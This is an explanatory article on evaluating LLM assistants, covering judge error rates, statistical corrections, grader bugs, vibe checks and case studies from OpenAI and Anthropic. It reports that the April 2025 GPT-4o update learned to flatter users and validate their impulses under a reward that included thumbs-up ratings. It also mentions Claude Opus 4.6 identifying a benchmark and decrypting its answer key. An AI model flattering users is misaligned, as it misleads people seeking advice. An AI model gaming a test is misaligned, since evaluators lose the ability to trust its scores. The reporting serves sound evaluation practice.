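Finding the failures is the hard part. If the assistant forgets an earlier message in 6% of conversations, the developer would have to read about 1,700 random ones to find 100 failures. It's quicker to search for likely cases, such as conversations in which a customer writes "as I said". If the developer instead ran the judge and confirmed what it flagged, the test set would leave out the failures that the judge misses, and the judge would look better than it is.

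Suppose that the developer has 200 labels and puts 80 in the test set, half of them failures. The judge gives these verdicts:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 real failures | 32 | 8 |
| 40 good replies | 2 | 38 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good replies that it passes, here 38 of 40, or 95%. Many papers count correct answers as positives, which swaps the two rates. With so few examples, both rates are very uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for the TPR runs from 65% to 90%, so the judge might miss anywhere from about one failure in ten to one in three. For the TNR, the interval runs from 83% to 99%.

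Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is useful for checking whether two people apply the criterion the same way. If they don't, the developer should fix the criterion before looking for faults in the judge. Kappa is less suitable for describing the judge because it depends on how common failures are. Kappa is 0.75 on this test set, but it would be 0.36 on live conversations if only 2% of them failed and the judge's error rates stayed the same.

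*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by TPR + TNR − 1, which is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and it doesn't change with the failure rate. The difference a judge measures between two failure rates is the real difference multiplied by *J*. With a *J* of 0.75, a drop in failures from 6% to 2% lowers the share of flagged replies by three points instead of four.

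But *J* gives both kinds of error equal weight, though one is usually worse than the other. For forgotten messages, the shop may prefer a judge that misses a few cases to one that wastes an employee's time with false alarms. If the shop needed a judge to detect replies that could get a customer hurt, it would accept many false alarms.

### From flagged replies to real failures

Suppose the judge flags 90 of last month's 1,000 refund conversations as failures. The real failure rate is probably not 9%, because some flags are false alarms and the judge has missed some failures.

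Let *θ* be the real failure rate and *q* the share of conversations that the judge flags. The judge correctly flags a share TPR of the failures and wrongly flags a share 1 − TNR of the good conversations, so

*q* = TPR × *θ* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *θ*)

Collecting the terms with *θ* gives

*q* = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × *θ*

and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*q* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.75, or about 5.3%. Of the 90 flags, roughly 43 are real failures and 47 are false alarms. The judge missed about 10 other failures.

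Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges and note that the raw rate can be wrong in either direction. For the shop's judge, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 20% of conversations really fail and too low when more than 20% do. The formula can also give impossible results. If the judge flagged 4% of conversations, the estimate would be −1.3%, which the shop should take to mean that the true rate is close to zero or that the TNR is higher than it thought.

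The correction fixes the total, but it doesn't identify which flags are wrong. Suppose the developer improves the assistant until only 20 conversations in 1,000 fail. The judge catches 16 of them, but it also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 good conversations. Only 16 of its 65 flags, about 25%, are now correct, although its error rates haven't changed. This share is called precision. Yan finds accuracy too coarse for checking evaluators and wants at least precision and recall (another name for the TPR). With precision this low, an employee should read the flagged conversations before anyone acts on them.

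### How certain is the corrected rate?

The 5.3% depends on error rates that the developer estimated from only 80 labels. If the judge had wrongly flagged one more of the 40 good replies, the estimate would have been 2.1%.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that takes this into account. With *n* conversations, *m*₁ labelled failures and *m*₀ labelled good replies, the variance of the estimate is about

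[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

With their adjustments for small samples, the shop's 95% interval runs from 0% to 13%. Having the judge read more conversations would barely narrow it, because the 40 good replies in the test set account for about 92% of the variance. With 400 good replies and the same TNR, the interval would be about 2% to 9%. Good replies are also much easier to find than failures. For a judge like this one, their formula suggests labelling about five good replies for every failure, rather than the equal numbers that suit developing a judge.

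The shop may not need the judge for this, because it can count the failures in a random sample of conversations labeled by the expert. By Lee and colleagues' formula, even if this judge reads an unlimited number of conversations, it gives a more precise estimate than counting the same number of human labels only if between about 12.5% and 67.5% of conversations fail. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any of them. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

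The judge is still worth having if the shop reuses it. The shop can use it to evaluate a new prompt or next month's conversations without collecting another 400 labels, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

A team with fresh random labels can also combine them with the judge's verdicts instead of choosing between them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, recommend a method called PPI++, or a close equivalent. It starts with the failure rate in the human labels and adjusts it by how unusual the labelled sample looks to the judge:

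estimate = human rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on the other conversations − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

Suppose the expert labels 200 of the 1,000 conversations and finds 12 failures, or 6%. The judge flags 10% of those 200 but only 8.75% of the other 800. The labelled sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate should be below 6%. The software chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible, and with a *λ* of 0.4 the result is 5.5%. If the judge is useless, *λ* is close to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

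Chen and colleagues compared the methods on chatbot preferences, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about 90% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100.

But PPI++ needs labelled conversations that are representative of the ones the shop wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if failures are more common in the labelled set than in live use, as they are in a test set that is half failures. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't have this problem. So the shop should use PPI++ when it has a new random sample, and Rogan–Gladen when it only has the set it built to test the judge.

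### Comparing two versions with one judge

The judge is harder to use when the shop is choosing between two versions of the assistant. Suppose both versions forget an earlier message in 5% of conversations, but the new one often asks customers to confirm details ("You said the jacket was a gift, is that right?"). The judge sometimes wrongly labels these questions as forgetting, so its TNR is 95% for the old version and 90% for the new one.

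The judge then flags 8.75% of the old version's conversations and 13.5% of the new one's. If the developer corrects both rates using the TPR of 80% and TNR of 95% measured on the old version, the estimates are 5% and 11.3%. The correction widens the false gap from 4.75 points to 6.3 because it divides the gap by *J*.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example that is much worse. LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing.

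Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at about 15 points. No method could fully correct for such a poor judge.

Fiedler recommends labelling outputs from each version, then reporting the judge's *J* for each and the difference between them, with intervals. A large difference is a reason not to use shared error rates, but they can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models were practically tied, and the data were consistent with the judge being equally good on both. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

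For an important decision, the shop's expert should label a random sample of outputs from both versions without knowing which version produced each output. If the judge and the expert disagree about which version is better, the shop should trust the expert.

### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Developers sometimes test a judge by running it several times on the same outputs. This shows how much its verdicts vary, but not whether they are correct.

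In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, score each of 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But the correlation between their scores and the average of nine people's ratings was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. On average, Llama scored the responses 23 points higher than people did.

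Disagreement among the people can't explain this, because the average correlation between pairs of people was 0.97. The two judges agreed with each other (0.53) more than either agreed with people, so a second judge's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right. Performance depended heavily on the subject. On mathematics, the correlation with people was 0.51 for Qwen and 0.03 for Llama.

Both judges date from 2024, and the responses came from a tiny GPT-2 model, so these correlations are weak evidence of how well a current model would judge refund conversations. The distinction doesn't depend on the model, since any judge that passes every conversation is perfectly consistent but has a TPR of zero.

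### When the grader is at fault

Code-based graders can also be consistently wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent).

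Most of that gain came from the scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark team's account, reports that changing the scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%. Marking eight wrongly graded tasks as correct, and removing a ninth that nobody could complete because its data had gone offline, then raised it to 95%.

To avoid rejecting correct answers, the team ran each task by hand three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval based on those runs. But when all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Nobody noticed while the best agents scored around 20%, because few of them got far enough to give a nearly perfect answer. As agents improve, grading errors may account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

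The shop can catch many such errors before it trusts a test. Anthropic suggests writing a reference solution for each task, a known correct result that should pass every check. Testing an assistant that does nothing, which should fail, is just as useful. The CORE-Bench team reports that τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, originally counted empty responses as successes. If a capable agent fails a task every time in many trials, Anthropic assumes the task is probably at fault. Someone should also keep reading traces of both passes and failures, since people are much less likely to notice a wrong pass.

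### Combining the checks

A team with a check for each failure mode soon has a dozen pass rates, and managers will want one number. Husain and Shankar suggest a pass-all rate, the share of conversations that pass every check, and discourage complicated weighted averages for the same reason that they discourage scales. Anyone who wants more detail can look at the individual checks.

Adding a check can lower a pass-all rate but never raise it, so the shop can't compare this month's rate with last month's if it has added a check in between. The judges' false alarms also add up. If five judges each have a TNR of 95% and make their errors independently, a flawless conversation has only a 77% chance of passing all five. The developer should fix or remove the judges that raise the most false alarms before concluding that the assistant is bad.

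It often makes sense to report two pass-all rates, one for failures that should block a release, such as a forbidden refund, and one for failures the shop can tolerate for now.

### Easy sets and hard sets

The conversations in a test set also need a purpose. Anthropic distinguishes regression evals, which check that an agent can still do what it used to do, from capability evals, which contain tasks it struggles with. An agent should pass nearly 100% of a regression set, but its pass rate on a capability set should start low so that there is room to see improvement.

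Combining easy and hard cases into one score can hide regressions. Suppose the shop has 50 of each, and a new prompt solves ten more hard cases but fails five easy ones that used to pass. The combined score rises by five points. With separate scores, the shop would see the easy set fall from 100% to 90% and could find out why before releasing the prompt.

A single failure in the regression set doesn't always mean the assistant has gotten worse, though. If the assistant handles each of 30 cases correctly 99% of the time, there is a 26% chance that at least one will fail in any run. Rerunning the failed case a few times usually shows whether something has changed. The shop should investigate even one failure of the $100 rule.

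Hard cases become easy as models improve, and Anthropic moves them to the regression set once the agent passes them reliably. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests didn't include the longer, more complex tasks on which the model had improved. Husain and Shankar are more willing to retire a test that always passes, but they differ from Anthropic mainly over cost. They would run a code assertion on every change even if it never fails, but would run an expensive judge that never finds a failure perhaps every two weeks. If the failure would be very damaging, such as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information, they would run even an expensive judge before each release.

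Judges need maintenance even when the test cases stay the same. If the provider replaces the model behind the judge, the developer has to rerun the judge on the labelled examples, because its TPR and TNR may have changed. If the head of customer service changes the criterion, the labels are out of date. When the developer adds test cases, they can also run the old version of the assistant on them, so that the next comparison uses the same cases for both versions.

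## What do informal checks catch that formal tests miss?

Even well-maintained tests cover only the failures that somebody thought to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well on formal tests, then withdrew it within days. Some of the company's testers had sensed before the release that something was wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considers this behaviour a safety concern and notes that people now use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

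OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Offline evaluations measured the model on fixed datasets covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Experienced model designers also spent a lot of time talking to the model. OpenAI informally calls this a "vibe check" and relies on it to catch what the other tests might miss.

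OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few people felt vaguely uneasy about it. It launched the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

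The A/B test may have looked good partly because of how OpenAI had trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to produce more of the responses that earn a high reward, and the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that reward. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. If so, the model had learned to earn thumbs-ups before being tested on a measure that counted them, which is a textbook setting for Goodhart's law. OpenAI doesn't say how much the user ratings contributed.

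In a 2025 post on the affair, also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Simon Willison argues that the biggest mistake was letting automated evals and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees, and writes that the testers were picking up on a blind spot in its metrics. But it is easier to see in hindsight that the testers were right. OpenAI doesn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved.

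Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that some testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. If an update makes them uneasy, the chance that it is faulty is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. Most such updates would be fine, so cancelling them all would be a mistake, but it would be well worth delaying the launch for a few days to find out what bothers the testers.

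OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking a launch on qualitative signals alone, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. The account dates from a week after the launch,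 so it can't show whether these changes worked.

### Bugs that an average can hide

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude. They made some of its replies worse in August and early September 2025, and the company's evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting.

One bug sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Another bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error. The third bug came from a shortcut for finding the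 most probable tokens, which occasionally dropped the most probable one. This error depended on things like batch size and which operations had run before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes an average score. If a model normally passes 90% of a test and every misrouted request fails, the score falls to 89.3%. By the usual formula for comparing two pass rates, detecting that drop reliably takes about 28,000 questions per version. If the fault affected 16% of requests, about 100 would be enough, but only if someone ran them during the worst hour and on the affected servers. Anthropic also found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A grader that checks only the final answer would pass a reply in which Claude recovered, but a user would still notice a Thai word in the middle of it.

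Users can notice such a bug sooner because it affects them unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so a few people got one bad reply after another while most saw nothing unusual. Daily users also knew what Claude's replies were normally like. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

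Even so, Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, although users had begun reporting worse replies early that month. It couldn't easily distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. The three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic's engineers normally do informal spot checks and release changes to a small group first, but this didn't prevent the problem either.

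Sorting complaints by failure mode can reveal a bug that the total count hides. If the shop usually gets 20 complaints a week about the refund assistant, and they arrive independently, any count from 12 to 29 is within the normal range. A bug that adds five a week would probably go unnoticed. But if an employee sorts the complaints, and "forgot what I told it" normally comes up once a week, five more would stand out. By chance alone, the shop would see five or more such complaints in about one week in 270.

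In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters, the kind of narrow check a developer might write after a user complains about a stray Thai word.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

About half a year later, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in March and April 2026.

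On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, so the model spent less time thinking before it acted. Internal evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic considered the trade worthwhile. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and on April 7 the company reversed the change. The evaluations had detected the loss but couldn't measure how much users would mind it.

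A change on March 26 was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and dogfooding (using one's own product at work). Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took over a week.

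The last change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations had shown no problem. When Anthropic investigated the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

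Anthropic doesn't report the size of that evaluation or a margin of error. Running more evaluations also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of showing a drop where there is none, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop. Reverting to the old prompt was sensible whether or not the drop was real, because it had little downside.

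The cases from both companies don't fit a simple story in which people notice what tests miss:

| Change | Formal tests | Checks by staff | Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | Looked good | Some testers felt it was slightly off | A/B users liked it; problem clear within days of release |
| Infrastructure bugs, 2025 | Didn't register the decline | Spot checks didn't prevent it | Complained early, but in confusing ways |
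| Lower reasoning effort | Showed a small loss | Agreed with the tests | Said it felt less intelligent |
| Deleted reasoning | Passed | Missed it | Said it was forgetful and repetitive |
| Word limits | Passed at first; a broader set showed a 3% drop | Missed it for weeks | Complained of worse responses in general |

Users caught most of the problems in this table, but the GPT-4o row shows that they also approved a faulty model. Users in the A/B test were rating the replies they received, and flattery is pleasant. Users are better at noticing when a familiar tool gets worse at a task they know well.

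Anthropic's staff missed these problems partly because many of them weren't using the same product as customers. The company now wants more of them to use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to roll out more gradually any change that might reduce intelligence. It says the fixes were possible because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

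### Studying the vibe check itself

Itzhak and colleagues also asked the people they surveyed, mostly technical volunteers, what they look for when they test a model informally. Correctness was the most common answer, at 92%, followed by clarity at 59% and fit with their own way of working at 41%. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure, respondents most often chose fit with their workflow and style.

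The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and include a subjective judgement. The researchers used language models to extract the individual tests, then checked and corrected the results. They chose the 40 for variety, so the collection illustrates what people do but can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

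From these sources, the researchers define vibe-testing as adapting both what you test and how you judge the response. People vary the prompt, such as the type of task, the amount of context and how much they leave unsaid. They also judge the response on different qualities, such as correctness, clarity, mental effort, tone and whether the model resists what they want it to do. Two people can therefore disagree because they asked for different things or because they wanted different things from the same answer.

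Itzhak and colleagues tested whether this matters in their experiment with four invented programmers. If only one model solved a problem, it won. Otherwise the result depended on the LLM judges' verdicts on several qualities, weighted by that user's priorities. These are the shares of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model:

| Invented user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalised rewording |
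| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| Researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced | 91% | 93% | 58% |

When judges chose the better answer for a beginner, GPT-5.1 lost to the weaker GPT-OSS-20B almost every time if the problem had its usual wording, but usually won once the prompt said that the user was a beginner who needed clear explanations. This is probably because GPT-5.1 tends to give short solutions unless the prompt asks for more, whereas GPT-OSS-20B explains things like a tutor. Both models solved nearly all the original problems, so the judges were mostly choosing between correct answers. The effect varied a lot between models, and the ranking of two Qwen models of different sizes hardly changed.

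An apparent reversal this large needs checking by people, but the human check was inconclusive. Six graduate students compared pairs of answers. On the original prompts, they agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the LLM judges 89% of the time. On the personalised prompts, these rates were 40% and 50%, no better than chance. The three LLM judges always agreed with each other on the personalised prompts, but the researchers had selected comparisons on which at least two judges agreed.

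The students made only eight personalised comparisons, and they found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them. Their disagreement with the judges is therefore weak evidence that the judges were wrong. But the reversals depend on personalised prompts, and the students' comparisons don't support the judges on those prompts. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts may partly reflect the judges' own preferences.

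Some of the results also depend on which models judge the answers and reword the prompts. GPT-5.1 was one of the judges of its own answers. Without votes from models that were also competing, its share for the advanced user fell from 88% with the original wording to 40% with the personalised one. When a Qwen model personalised the prompts instead, GPT-5.1's share for the beginner rose from 4% to only 40%, so the preference didn't reverse. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent. A short experiment suggests that longer prompts aren't the whole explanation, since adding just one to three words, such as "simple" in "Write a simple function", raised the beginner's share from 3% to 16%.

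An earlier system, *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), instead starts from the models' outputs and looks for traits, or "vibes", that distinguish one model from another. By default, it does this in three rounds of 20 samples each. It then tests the ten most distinctive traits on prompts it hasn't used before. It calculates how consistently graders recognise each trait (Cohen's kappa) and how well the traits predict both which model wrote an output and which output people prefer.

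Each test rules out a different kind of useless impression. Agreement comes first because two people may not mean the same thing by "warm". Even if everyone agrees on a trait, it may be equally common in both models. And a trait that identifies the model perfectly, such as frequent use of headings, may not affect what users prefer. Dunlap and colleagues also compared the traits their system found with ones people had found, and applied the system to summaries, mathematics and image captions. According to Itzhak and colleagues, the system's main limit is that it describes preferences across a population, so it can't show which model suits a particular user.

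### Do product teams need evals?

Many developers work from impressions without measuring them. Olshansky, an engineer writing in the days of GPT-4 and Llama 3, claimed that 99% of language model evaluations were vibe checks, though the figure is a guess. He says the habit is older than chatbots, and recalls judging early mixed-reality software at Magic Leap by whether it looked good. At Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, his team judged whether risky manoeuvres looked safe and used those judgements to build a reference dataset, so the informal judgement was the first step of a formal test.

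This became a public argument in 2025, when a widely shared post said that Claude Code, one of the most successful AI products, didn't use evals. The podcast host Aakash described product managers who had promoted evals at work and suddenly had to defend them to their bosses.

The Claude Code team relied partly on its own judgement when it chose how the product would find relevant files. In Latent Space's interview *Claude Code*, lead engineer Boris Cherny said the team had tried an index of the code, then let the model search the files itself for as long as it needed. He said the second approach "outperformed everything", based mostly on vibes, with some internal benchmarks. He also had practical reasons for the choice, since an index goes out of date and has to be stored somewhere secure.

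Much of the argument was between companies with products to sell. The Ben's Bites newsletter *any model in your cli* collected the main posts. Ankur Goyal, who runs the evaluation company Braintrust, argued that A/B testing couldn't keep up with AI. Ben Hylak of Raindrop, which sells monitoring for AI agents in live use, disagreed. A writer named Alex called evals a scam, though he mainly objected to letting an outside company that doesn't know a product decide what to measure.

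Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals*, which openly admits the company's commercial interest, makes a serious case that evals become a collection of known problems, because a team usually finds a failure before adding it to them. Users then ask for things that no one imagined. Raindrop compares this with ordinary software. When programs shipped on CD-ROM, a bug could take years to fix, so developers tested heavily. Once they could fix a bug in minutes, it made sense to test the critical parts and watch for errors in the rest. Raindrop recommends writing around 100 test cases for known problems, then releasing to a small share of users and looking for signs of trouble.

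The argument about known problems is right, and the bugs at Anthropic support it. But Raindrop goes too far when it treats live use as the true test. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in live use, and the result was misleading because the signals it tracked couldn't distinguish a helpful reply from a flattering one. Raindrop's own product looks for customer-defined signals, such as an agent stuck in a loop. Someone still has to define those signals and check that the software detects them correctly, as with an LLM judge. Raindrop itself says it couldn't safely change its detection methods without evals.

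Shankar replied on her own site with *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*. According to Ben's Bites, she argues that expertise can let a team do without fixed metrics, and that an expert who regularly uses a product and improves it based on that experience is already doing evals. On this view, teams that say they don't do evals are mostly misdescribing their work.

This settles some of the dispute, but partly by broadening what counts as an eval. If an eval is a repeatable test with a recorded result, an expert's daily use doesn't qualify. If Cherny's team had to justify its choice of search a year later, "it just felt better" would be hard to check. Shankar's more important point holds under either definition. The Claude Code team was constantly judging its work, so a team that neither measures nor uses its own product can't cite Claude Code as a precedent.

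The team has since moved towards formal tests. In Willison's 2026 interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, product manager Cat Wu describes a set of outside evals and a larger set of internal ones, which mainly test whether the agent completes its tasks correctly. The team is also building evals for behaviours that annoy people, such as telling users it's time to go to sleep, or finishing two of five parts and asking whether to continue. She says the evals don't yet cover everything and the team isn't completely confident about the effect of each change to the system prompt.

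### Evaluation for show

By 2026, some of the criticism had shifted from teams without evals to teams with useless ones. In *Eval Theatre* (2026), Steve, who blogs about product management, describes test suites that have never caught anything or affected a decision, and whose score goes from 0.71 to 0.74 without anyone knowing what either number means.

He thinks serious AI products without an eval suite are now uncommon, but that impression may reflect the companies and articles he comes across. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had no curated test set. The problem he describes doesn't depend on how common evals are, though, and he gives four questions for finding it.

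- Does the score fall if the team deliberately brings back a failure it has already fixed?
- Has anyone compared the judge's verdicts with a person's?
- Did someone who knows the subject help to design the tests?
- Can the team name the last decision that changed because of a result?

The first question is the easiest to answer. The shop's developer could put last year's policy page back in a test copy of the assistant and run the whole suite. If the score doesn't change, the suite can't detect a fault that has already reached customers. Anthropic did something similar after the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, rerunning its automated code review on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't, which gave Anthropic a concrete reason to let its reviewer see more code.

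The last question is too strict, because a regression suite that always passes may not have changed a decision for months but would still stop a release if it failed. A fairer question is what the team would do if the result were bad. If a manager has already promised the release to a customer and no result would delay it, the test is only a formality.

Steve also says that good tests miss things because test inputs are cleaner than real ones and whoever wrote them usually knew what the failure looked like. He cites an extreme example in which Claude Opus 4.6 was given 1,266 hard web search questions. On two of them, it worked out that the question probably came from a benchmark, identified which one, and decrypted the answer key. He doubts that a normal business product needs to worry about this. A more ordinary problem is that the refund developer's test customer always gives the purchase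 date and never changes the subject.

### When informal checks are enough

Claude Code's makers had advantages that most teams lack. They write software all day, so they are both expert judges of the product and typical users. Goyal told Aakash that engineers who build coding tools have relatively good intuition about what other engineers want. They also see results quickly, because code either runs or fails. If a change they are trying out among themselves turns out to be bad, they lose an afternoon. Steve warns that a lot of general advice about evals is really advice about coding agents, and that doctors don't try out a clinical tool between patients.

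The refund developer is in a much weaker position. They aren't a customer, they already know the return policy, and they may not hear for weeks that a reply was wrong. They can still rely on reading replies when they change the greeting. The more accommodating prompt is riskier because it causes 60 extra forbidden refunds a month, or about two a day. The shop loses little if someone notices the next morning and restores the old prompt, but it will have paid out all 60 if it only finds out from its accounts at the end of the month.

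The number of failures before anyone notices matters as much as the failure rate. A team with expert daily users, quick feedback and an easy way to undo changes can take risks that would be reckless elsewhere, but it has to fix problems before they cause harm. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days, which is fast for software, but some people may have already acted on the newer version's advice.

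Even daily use by experts fails as a check if they use a different version from the one users get. It also becomes less reliable as a product grows, because the people who build it become less typical of its users. Anthropic says informal checks stop being enough after the early prototypes, once an agent is live and growing. From then on, teams without evals face weeks of testing each time a better model comes out, while competitors with evals can switch in days.

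Some options fall between informal checks and formal tests. The Claude Code team shares new features with everyone at Anthropic first, and releases them only if enough employees use them and keep using them. Willison reports that the company sets these thresholds in advance. Each employee forms an impression of a feature, and the company records whether they keep using it. This shows whether a feature is useful to people like Anthropic's employees, though it would be a poor test of whether a rarely used safeguard works.

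### From an impression to a test

OpenAI's testers felt that something about GPT-4o was off, but nobody turned that feeling into a test in time. They could have collected the replies that bothered them and looked for a pattern. If they suspected that the model agreed too readily, they could have predicted that it would praise a weak business plan more when the user claimed to have written it than when the user said it was a stranger's. They could then have had the old and new versions judge the same 100 plans under both descriptions. This example is hypothetical, because OpenAI doesn't describe its later sycophancy tests.

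The same approach works for small products. Suppose the shop's developer edits the assistant's prompt, reads a dozen replies, and feels that they have become "a bit pushy". With so few replies, that impression could easily be due to chance. The developer saves them and looks for what caused it, much as in error analysis. In three of them, the customer asked for a refund and the assistant offered an exchange first.

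The developer now suspects that the new prompt makes the assistant offer unwanted exchanges more often. To test this hypothesis, they run 100 other refund requests through both versions. An employee marks each reply that offers an exchange, without knowing which version produced it. The original dozen can't count as evidence because the developer based the hypothesis on them.

Suppose that, on the same 100 requests, the old version offers an exchange in four replies and the new one in 18, including two requests where both do. The increase is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 22, so the impression was right. If the two versions had offered exchanges equally often, the replies could still have been pushy in some other way. The developer might then measure how often the assistant asks customers to reconsider.

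The test that comes out of an informal impression is sometimes much simpler than the impression itself. Steve retells the case of Teresa Torres, who built an AI coach for people learning to interview customers. The coach tended to suggest overly general questions, such as ones about someone's typical morning. Torres knew interviewing well enough to realise that a few words, such as "usually" and "typically", nearly always indicated a bad question. A short piece of code that looked for these words, rather than an LLM judge that understands interviewing, caught almost everything a human reviewer did, with few false alarms.

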